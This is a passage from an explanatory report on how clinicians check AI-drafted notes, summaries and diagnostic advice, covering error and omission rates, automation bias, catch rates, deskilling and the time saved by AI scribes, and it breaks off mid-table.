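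The model was also a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer ones probably invent less. But omissions have persisted. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports on a 2025 pilot in which doctors gave feedback on 100 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. They found hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*

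Past errors give the reviewer some idea of where to look. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages appear to be shares of all 191 hallucinations (40, 20 and 10), which would put nearly half of the 84 major ones in the plan. The plan also gives the next nurse or doctor their instructions, so it deserves the slowest reading. Major omissions mostly concerned the patient's current problem (55%) or their history, medicines and allergies (35%), and only 10% concerned the plan and the clinician's explanations.

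### Why omissions are harder to see

Omissions are harder to notice than invented sentences, because nothing in the note prompts the reader to think of what is missing. Asgari and colleagues had doctors look for hallucinations by checking each sentence of the note against the transcript. To find omissions, the doctors had to go through about 110 transcript sentences per consultation and look for each relevant one in the note. Few clinicians have time to do that between patients, so most rely on memory.

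Clinicians also have to decide whether a missing detail matters, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider health care, notes that deciding what a record can safely omit takes judgment. A summary of Anna's visit can omit her conversation about her sick children, but it has to include her five days of calf pain.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, found the same pattern in commercial products. They played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven scribes, and all seven made errors. Omissions made up 84% of the errors. Doctors rated 5.3% of omissions as serious, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations, but omissions were so common that they accounted for 60% of the serious errors.

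The drafts most often left out normal findings, symptoms the patient had described, and personal context such as stress at work or a fear of cancer. Draper and colleagues suggest that clinicians check these first. A short checklist that also includes medicines, allergies and follow-up would give clinicians something besides memory to compare the draft with.

The length of a draft is a poor guide to what it leaves out. Most of the scribes wrote about as much for an 11-minute consultation as for a five-minute one, and longer drafts did not have significantly fewer errors. The number of errors depended more on the consultation. The median was zero when the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan for a headache, but five when the doctor was unsure about a rash. Clinicians can probably prevent some errors by saying the diagnosis and plan aloud, although this won't help much when they don't yet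 know what is wrong.

A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that catching an error in a fluent draft is harder than writing the note, because writing makes the doctor think through the visit. A doctor who reaches "allergies" while typing a note may notice that they forgot to ask. A draft with no allergies section is less likely to remind them. Doctors therefore have good reason to recall the visit before opening the draft.

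### Record summaries and messages

Clinicians can't rely much on memory to check a summary of a record they have never read. In one of the Stanford summaries, the AI correctly wrote that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. But it left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A later doctor might have thought that the original infection still needed treatment. One physician thought the summary was likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk, so even people who have found the same omission can disagree about how much it matters.

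Summaries can also get a single important word wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes one that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a summary plausibly but wrongly stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. The reviewer went back to the full record and found that the patient had simply tolerated the lower dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

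A doctor checking a summary can sensibly look up only the facts that the next decision depends on, since reading the whole record would defeat the summary's purpose. Before changing a diabetes drug, the doctor should open the latest blood results and the current prescription, but can skip the account of a broken wrist in 2009.

To check a draft reply to a patient, the clinician needs both the patient's message and the record. The reply should answer the patient's question, state any drug and dose correctly, and promise nothing the clinic won't do. The clinician also has to consider whether the patient has described something that needs an appointment today instead of a reply.

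Some errors matter more in a message than in a note. One of the scribes that Draper and colleagues tested wrote that a patient should contact a service, when the service was going to contact the patient. A colleague might spot this error in a note, but a patient who received it in a message would probably act on it. A missing warning can be as harmful as a false statement. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the research, makes this point about contraindications (reasons why a patient should not take a drug).

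### Signing the note and keeping a trace

By signing, the clinician confirms that they have checked the text. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing* describes a workflow in which the provider attests that they performed the services and verified the note. The record system then locks the note and keeps an audit trail. McDonald warns that a scribe's note in the record counts as reviewed and approved even if the clinician never looked at it.

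A record of the edits can show that a clinician changed a draft, which may help in a dispute. It also lets the hospital compare drafts with signed notes to learn what its AI scribe gets wrong. But if the record shows no edits, the draft may have needed none, or the clinician may not have read it.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much to keep. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Shah recommends putting reviewed content in the medical record, keeping drafts under a separate retention policy, and storing technical logs in governance files. Flynn warns that keeping too much creates risk in a lawsuit, but Berz argues that a court may also hold missing material against a clinic. Keeping drafts and edits outside the chart for a fixed period seems a reasonable compromise.

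Errors are easiest to contain before the clinician signs the note. Klang (2026) points out that people copy signed notes, and other AI tools summarise them and turn them into codes, so a small error can compound across a patient's record. An invented penicillin allergy might then appear in both a referral letter and a discharge summary, and a doctor who compared the two would think they confirmed each other.

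### Checking a suggested diagnosis or treatment

Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen for a man's painful knee and cites a guideline. The doctor should first check what information the chatbot had. If nobody entered the patient's list of medicines, the chatbot could not have considered them.

The doctor should then open the guideline to check that it exists and supports the chatbot's claim. *Large language models in healthcare* found that fluent answers sometimes came with invented references. Developers often try to prevent this by having the software retrieve documents before it answers. Those documents may be outdated, incomplete or irrelevant, so advice based on a real reference can still be bad.

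Finally, the doctor has to decide whether the advice fits this patient. If the man takes apixaban, adding ibuprofen raises his risk of serious bleeding, and the doctor should probably choose something else, even if the guideline is correct that ibuprofen helps most people with knee pain.

Clinicians check AI output in different ways. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use software that predicts a patient's risk and shows which test results drove the prediction. Senior clinicians examined the data to challenge the software's logic, while junior ones used its output to organise their own analysis. The juniors' approach is riskier because they may miss whatever the software missed. The software made clinicians more confident, but their accuracy stayed about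 the same. Seeing the reasons for a prediction may therefore reassure clinicians without helping them find its mistakes.

### What reviewers found in Nairobi

In a study from Kenya, doctors checked AI advice from real consultations. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, had added GPT-4o to its record system. Most Penda clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. An officer entered notes on the visit, pressed a button and got several paragraphs of advice, which they were free to ignore.

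Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of physicians review 1,469 of these responses from July to September 2024, along with the officers' notes before and after the advice. These were the main findings:

| Finding | Cases | Share of all 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice agreed with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
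| AI response contained a hallucination | 50 | 3.4% |
| AI response contained potentially harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful AI advice was reflected in the final record | 67 | 4.6% |
| The officer's own first notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% |

Some of the hallucinations were easy for local staff to recognise. The model read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

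Harmful advice was more than twice as common as hallucination, so a reviewer who looks only for invented facts will miss much of it. Usually the model recommended an unsuitable drug (54 cases) or failed to mention an important alternative diagnosis (37). In one case it did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb.

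The model's advice in the study also depended on the quality of the officers' first notes. The physicians judged 23% of those notes to be totally inadequate or in need of significant improvement.

Of the 115 pieces of harmful advice, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the officer's final notes. The AI's advice removed or reduced the risk in only 118 (22%) of the 547 cases where the officer's first notes raised a concern. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

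This is worrying, but the 58% probably overstates how often the AI misled officers. The researchers reviewed the cases they had classed as major and found that many were judgment calls. Most involved an omission by the AI, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer who kept to their own plan in such a case had not adopted anything from the AI. The ratings were also somewhat subjective, since one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major cases. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

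An AI that agrees with a clinician's mistake does some harm, because the clinician loses a chance to correct it and may feel more certain than before. A clinician whose diagnosis the AI confirms should therefore ask whether it had any information they had not given it. If it had only their own notes, its agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

### What to do with an alarm

Suppose software screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 1% of them have. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90% of the patients with the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, so it clears 90% of the patients without it and wrongly flags the other 10%.

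| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms, about 8%, are correct. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones 99 to 1, so most alarms are false even though the software wrongly flags only a modest share of healthy patients.

An alarm here raises a patient's risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12. That is far too low to warrant treating everyone who is flagged, but too high to ignore. The clinician should find out more, starting with whatever is quick and safe. For a sepsis alarm, this might mean going to the bedside, repeating the temperature and blood pressure, and ordering a blood test if either looks abnormal. Examining 12 patients to find one with sepsis is worthwhile, but doing 12 biopsies to find one cancer is harder to justify, so a clinician would usually want another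 scan first.

The chance of disease also depends on what the clinician already knows about the patient. An alarm from this software is nine times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it (90% against 10%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of disease by nine. For an average patient, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, which is the 8% above. If a nurse already thinks a patient has a 20% chance of the disease, an alarm raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, or about 69%. Without an alarm, that patient still has a chance of nearly 3%, which may be too high to send them home.

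This arithmetic works only if the nurse's suspicion is based on something the software did not use. If the nurse and the software both relied on the same fever and fast pulse, multiplying the odds counts that evidence twice. The nurse adds more by noticing that the patient has become confused, or that the pulse is fast because the patient has just climbed the stairs.

A nurse who responds only to sepsis alarms will not find the one sick patient whom the software missed, whereas a radiologist who reads every scan has a chance to catch a missed case. Staff therefore have to keep observing the other 892 patients as carefully as they would without the software.

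### Reading the scan before or after the software

A radiologist using image-reading software can read the scan first and then look at the software's marks, or open the scan with the marks already on it. A radiologist who reads first has to search the whole image and reach a conclusion alone. The marks then serve as a second opinion, and the radiologist looks again wherever they differ from that conclusion. Writing down the first conclusion helps, because people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they had seen something all along.

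When the AI's marks are on the scan from the start, the radiologist begins by judging them. This is quicker than reading the scan alone first, and the marks may draw attention to something small. But the radiologist may search the rest of the image less thoroughly, and can't know what they would have concluded alone. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag.

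Some software makes it hard for a radiologist to read a scan first without being influenced by the software. If it moves suspected brain bleeds to the top of the list, the radiologist can guess that it has flagged the first scan of the morning, even when its marks are hidden. Moving the patient up the list is probably still worth it, because a brain bleed needs urgent attention.

Outside radiology, too, a doctor can settle on a likely diagnosis before asking a chatbot, or ask first and then judge whether the answer seems right. Penda's officers entered their notes before they asked for advice, so Agweyu and colleagues could compare the notes before and after. A hospital that works in this order gets a record of what the AI changed.

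Reading first takes longer, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and the clinician has a fair chance of finding it unaided. It is impractical for a record summary, because the software is meant to save the clinician from reading the record.

### What clinicians need for a proper check

Clinicians need access to the transcript to check a note drafted from it. AMIA's *Best Practices for Ambient Listening* (2025), from an American association for medical informatics, recommends linking the summary to the transcript, though not every vendor offers this. NHS England suggests that buyers ask whether users can see the transcript and correct it, including who said what. Such links make a suspicious sentence quick to check, but they don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. A better display would also highlight the parts of the transcript that the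 draft does not cover. The tool Asgari and colleagues built for their reviewers did something close to this by showing the best match in the note for each part of the transcript.

Clinicians also need time to check each draft, preferably straight after the visit. A doctor who leaves 20 drafts until the evening may no longer remember which patient denied having chest pain.

Researchers train clinicians before relying on their reviews. Asgari and colleagues required doctors to pass a test on the method before reviewing notes, and the physicians in the Nairobi study attended a half-day workshop and practised on sample cases. Clinicians who check AI output in their ordinary work may get much less training. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta named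 insufficient training as a barrier to using AI.

Examples of errors from the tool that staff use are more useful than general warnings that AI makes mistakes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff surveyed had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking histories. A new user who knows this can check those items first.

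Finally, the clinician needs the authority to overrule the software. Darla and colleagues showed mock alerts to 11 clinicians, and 10 preferred alerts that let them opt in to the AI's recommendation. The study was small and used only mock-ups, but the preference makes sense because an opt-in alert changes nothing until somebody agrees. Formal authority may not be enough. If a nurse can dismiss a sepsis alarm only by waking a senior doctor at 3 a.m., most nurses will order the blood test, even for a patient who looks well.

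## How often clinicians catch AI errors

There is no reliable estimate of how often clinicians catch AI errors in ordinary work. In one experiment, doctors corrected about a third of the errors that researchers had planted in draft messages to patients. In another, radiologists rejected roughly 70% of a model's wrong diagnoses when it suggested only one, but well under half when it suggested five and listed the wrong one first. Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis didn't always find the right one. Clinicians probably catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves, because people check less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong.

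### How many errors get through

If clinicians review N outputs, a share e of those outputs contain an error, and the clinicians catch a share d of the erroneous ones, the number of erroneous outputs that reach patients is:

N × e × (1 − d)

The following example uses invented figures to compare two AI tools that each draft 1,000 messages.

| | Older tool | More accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 3% | 1.5% |
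| Drafts with an error | 30 | 15 |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 18 | 3 |
| Errors that reach patients | 12 | 12 |

The newer tool makes half as many errors, but the same number reach patients because reviewers now miss 80% of errors instead of 40%.

This can happen only if the reviewers were fairly good to begin with. Reviewers who catch a third of errors already miss two-thirds, and that share can't double. They would miss 20 of the older tool's errors, but the newer tool makes only 15, so fewer would get through even if nobody read its drafts. A hospital with poor reviewers therefore gains from a more accurate tool however careless they become, but a hospital with good reviewers could lose much of the benefit if theirs become careless.

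The formula gives a wrong dose and a misspelt street name equal weight, so it is more useful if a hospital applies it only to serious errors. It also leaves out cases where reviewers introduce errors into correct drafts.

Hospitals usually don't know how often AI drafts contain errors or what share of those errors clinicians catch. Their records show what clinicians changed, but not the errors they missed. To estimate the catch rate, someone has to carefully check a sample of drafts and then the signed versions. If 3% of the drafts contained an error and 1.2% of the signed versions still do, the clinicians caught 60% of the errors.

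### Why checking fails

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. A 2023 experiment shows how strong this bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

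People also defer to bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they thought was either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so some of what looks like trust in machines may be trust in advice from any source.

AI software can mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

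Rare errors are hard to catch because people's attention declines when they watch a reliable system, an effect known as vigilance decrement. With the invented 1.5% error rate above, a doctor would read about 67 drafts for every one with an error, and few people could stay equally alert through all of them.

Fluent text makes AI errors harder to catch. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points if it gave only a prediction, and by 21.1 points if a language model explained the prediction in words. Xu and colleagues suggest that a written explanation seems complete, whereas viewers have to interpret a heat map or a set of similar pictures partly for themselves.

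Time pressure also increases reliance on automation, as AHRQ points out. Clinics often buy AI to reduce their staff's workload, but checking every output thoroughly adds some of that work back. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

AHRQ also says that clinicians may look less closely at an output that confirms what they already suspect, and that they may remember less about a patient if software wrote the note, because people remember information better when they produce it themselves. Poorer memory is a particular problem with AI scribes, since most clinicians check a draft against their memory of the visit. AHRQ gives no figures for either effect, so both may be small in practice.

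### Errors planted in patient messages

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the catch rate is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine, which PcMED Project summarises in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

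On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four drafts, and only one dealt with them all.

Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). They missed about two-thirds of the errors, so they must often have edited a draft and left the error in it. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would misjudge those drafts.

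In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, even though the group had just missed most of the errors.

Doctors might do better in their own clinics, where they know the patients and a mistake could hurt somebody. They might also do worse, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the study were wrong, which should have kept them more alert than a normal week of messages would. The study had only 20 physicians and four errors, so the true rate could be well above or below a third.

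### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from bad AI advice. Their randomised trial, published in NEJM AI in 2026, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for one group and put serious errors into three of the six for the other.

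The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average reasoning scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in the cases with errors was about twice as large.

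Physicians who were given flawed advice in some cases put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they did as well as the other group when the advice was sound, they were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That is well above the catch rate for patient messages, but it isn't quite a catch rate. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of these physicians never saw the errors.

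The trial compared good AI advice with bad and had no group without AI, so the physicians in the flawed group may have done worse partly because they lacked good advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped physicians somewhat, though it clearly didn't fully protect them from bad advice.

Medical students did much worse in a trial by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. The 111 students had not begun their main clinical training. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no explanation, a correct AI explanation, or a misleading one that sounded plausible. Solan (2026), in *Study*, gives the results:

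| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

The 21% is about what students would score by guessing if each question had five options. The trial therefore shows how persuasive text affects people who can't judge it, but it is weak evidence about experienced doctors working in a familiar field. A clinician who asks a chatbot about another specialty is perhaps between these two groups. Correct explanations barely helped, which is odd and makes the comparison between helpful and harmful AI hard to interpret.

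Students felt more confident when given any explanation. Those who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so advice to double-check when unsure would not have helped them much.

### When clinicians reject bad advice

Experienced clinicians often reject wrong output. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The researchers left the model's own mistakes in the advice and added none.

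When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists gave the same answer about 25% to 31% of the time. When the wrong diagnosis topped a list of five, they gave the same answer 63% to 80% of the time. Perhaps a list gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

These figures overstate how many errors the radiologists corrected, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. They also overstate how many radiologists the AI misled, because some of those who matched it would have made the same mistake alone. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same ones.

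Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose, since they got only 11.5% of the diagnoses right without AI. They often didn't follow correct advice either. The AI was right in about four cases out of five, yet with its help the physicians put the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time.

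Medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu attributes this to experts' ability to test an AI's reasoning against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the reasoning itself as part of the evidence. This fits the mammogram experiment, in which experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it.

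With real patients, too, clinicians don't adopt everything the software produces. In the Nairobi study, 48 of the 115 pieces of harmful advice did not appear in the clinicians' final notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A computer did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments, though the result would be the same if they had ignored it altogether.

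AI can improve care even if clinicians miss many of its errors, because it also helps them correct some of their own. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, junior doctors read children's X-rays first alone and then with AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. They missed 129 fractures alone and 100 with AI.

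The largest trial, in Sweden, covered 105,934 women in breast screening. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers, according to Sánchez. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, but it is good evidence that a hospital can benefit from AI without perfect reviewers.

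### Whether relying on AI erodes skill

If clinicians lose skill by relying on a tool, they may get worse at noticing its errors. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in a 2025 paper in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

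Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gives several reasons for caution in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for a marker that no longer appeared. Allan Tucker of Brunel University adds that the endoscopy department underwent major changes midway through the study.

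A change of habit would still matter to patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors using AI may spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong.

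In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating. They also suggest that the trials supporting AI in colonoscopy may overstate its benefit. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, they will do worse in the control group.

Later evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. For now, deskilling in colonoscopy is a plausible risk supported by one worrying study. Its effect on patients also depends on how often doctors work without the software. In an older trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a much larger change than the fall in Poland. A clinic that always uses AI might therefore still find more adenomas than it would have without it, although the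 two studies are not directly comparable.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce automation bias with warnings. They again gave physicians six cases with AI recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into three of the recommendations. All 72 physicians had AI training. Half saw only the recommendations. The others first learned how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, and then saw each recommendation with a red, amber or green light and a rating averaged from three other language models.

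Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, since coloured lights take almost no time to read. The trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the lights and how much from the accuracy figure. The lights may also work less well outside a trial. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but they may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. A green light on a wrong answer could then make a doctor trust it more.

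Explanations have had mixed results. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But the model also gave more correct answers when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant.

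Heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that influenced the software, seem less effective. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. When the heat maps led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

Xu and colleagues found a different benefit. With written explanations, primary care physicians were no more accurate than with a prediction alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. This can help doctors recognize when they are likely to be wrong and should ask a colleague.

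Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned physicians to form a view before or after seeing the AI's answer, to test whether forming one first helps. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first were more likely to show a pattern of being right only when the AI was right. This effect was largest (19 percentage points) when the AI's answer came with an explanation in words. But the order made no significant difference to physicians' final accuracy. The pattern is also a crude measure of deference, because it includes physicians who would have missed the diagnoses the AI got wrong even without seeing its answer. The case for forming a view first is therefore reasonable but not yet strong.

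An earlier attempt to help physicians match their trust in an AI to its accuracy did not improve their diagnoses. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who received this help still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

Supervision might help students. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, compare Teng and colleagues' trial with a study that followed 372 senior students for a year. Those students used AI on hospital wards under senior clinicians, and those who engaged more with the AI went on to report better critical thinking. Because they rated themselves, this is much weaker evidence than a test in which they had to find errors.

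Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well doctors work with and without it. The checks would show a hospital whether its staff were losing skill. Patients might get a slightly worse examination without AI, so simulated cases seem the fairer way to practise where they are available.

### Whether the results apply to stronger models

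Most of these experiments used models that are now old, and nearly all of them involved far more errors than clinicians would meet in ordinary work:

| Experiment | AI model | Wrong outputs | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft messages to patients | Not named by PcMED Project | 4 of 18 | Planted |
| Flawed advice to trained physicians | GPT-4o | 3 of 6 | Planted |
| Coloured warnings | ChatGPT-5.1 | 3 of 6 | Planted |
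| Misleading explanations for students | Not named by Solan | All 25 in one group | Planted |
| Radiologists with three formats of advice | GPT-4 | 4 to 7 of 20 | The model's own |
| Primary care physicians and skin diseases | An image classifier, with explanations by GPT-4V | About 2.5 of 12 | The model's own |

The age of the model matters less when researchers planted the errors, because those experiments mainly test the clinician. A doctor who accepts a plausible wrong diagnosis from GPT-4o would probably accept the same words from a newer model. Results based on models' own errors are harder to apply to newer models. GPT-4 made some mistakes that a radiologist could easily see. A stronger model would make fewer of those, so its remaining errors may be harder to catch.

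Stronger models should make fewer errors in their drafts, but they also give clinicians better reasons to trust them, which may lower the catch rate. Under the formula, patients could gain a lot or almost nothing. The experiments can't show which will happen, because they don't reproduce the long runs of correct output that wear down a reader's attention. In a trial with a 3% error rate, each doctor would have to read about 130 drafts to encounter four errors, and most doctors would not volunteer for that.

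## Time saved in drafting and time spent checking

In most controlled studies, AI scribes saved clinicians about a minute or less per note, and AI drafts of replies to patients saved little or no time overall. The savings are small partly because someone has to read what the software wrote. But clinicians who use scribes tend to report less burnout, so saved time may not be the main benefit.

### When a draft saves time

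The average time a clinician saves per draft is:

W − (R + pF)

W is the time it takes to write the text unaided, R the time to read the draft and compare it with its source, p the share of drafts that need correcting, and F the time to correct one.

Suppose a doctor needs six minutes to write a note and two minutes to check an AI scribe's draft, and 40% of drafts need a three-minute correction. Each draft then takes 3.2 minutes on average, which saves 2.8 minutes. If the doctor instead spends six minutes comparing each draft with the full transcript, the average rises to 7.2 minutes, which is 1.2 minutes longer than writing the note without the scribe. With these figures, the scribe saves time only if checking takes less than 4.8 minutes.

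Clinicians correct only the errors they notice, so a doctor who skims AI drafts spends less time both reading and correcting them. As a result, careless checking looks like greater efficiency in a hospital's time records.

The formula assumes that the draft replaces the writing, but decision support often replaces nothing. A radiologist who reads a scan alone and then looks at the software's marks spends W plus R, so the software adds time unless it makes the first reading quicker. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found some in which AI added time or workload. In a German study of software for prostate scans, reading times rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, apparently for the complex cases. In an American children's emergency department, a sepsis alert raised staff's workload scores from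 43 to 57.

### Minutes per note

A trial at UCLA Health randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. According to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX made no significant difference to time per note.

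Two nonrandomized studies also had comparison groups. One is *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, and the other is a study of 3,442 physicians that appears in the review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*. The UCLA times below come from UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

| Study | Time per note or visit with a scribe, before and after | Without a scribe, before and after | Extra saving with a scribe |
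|---|---|---|---|
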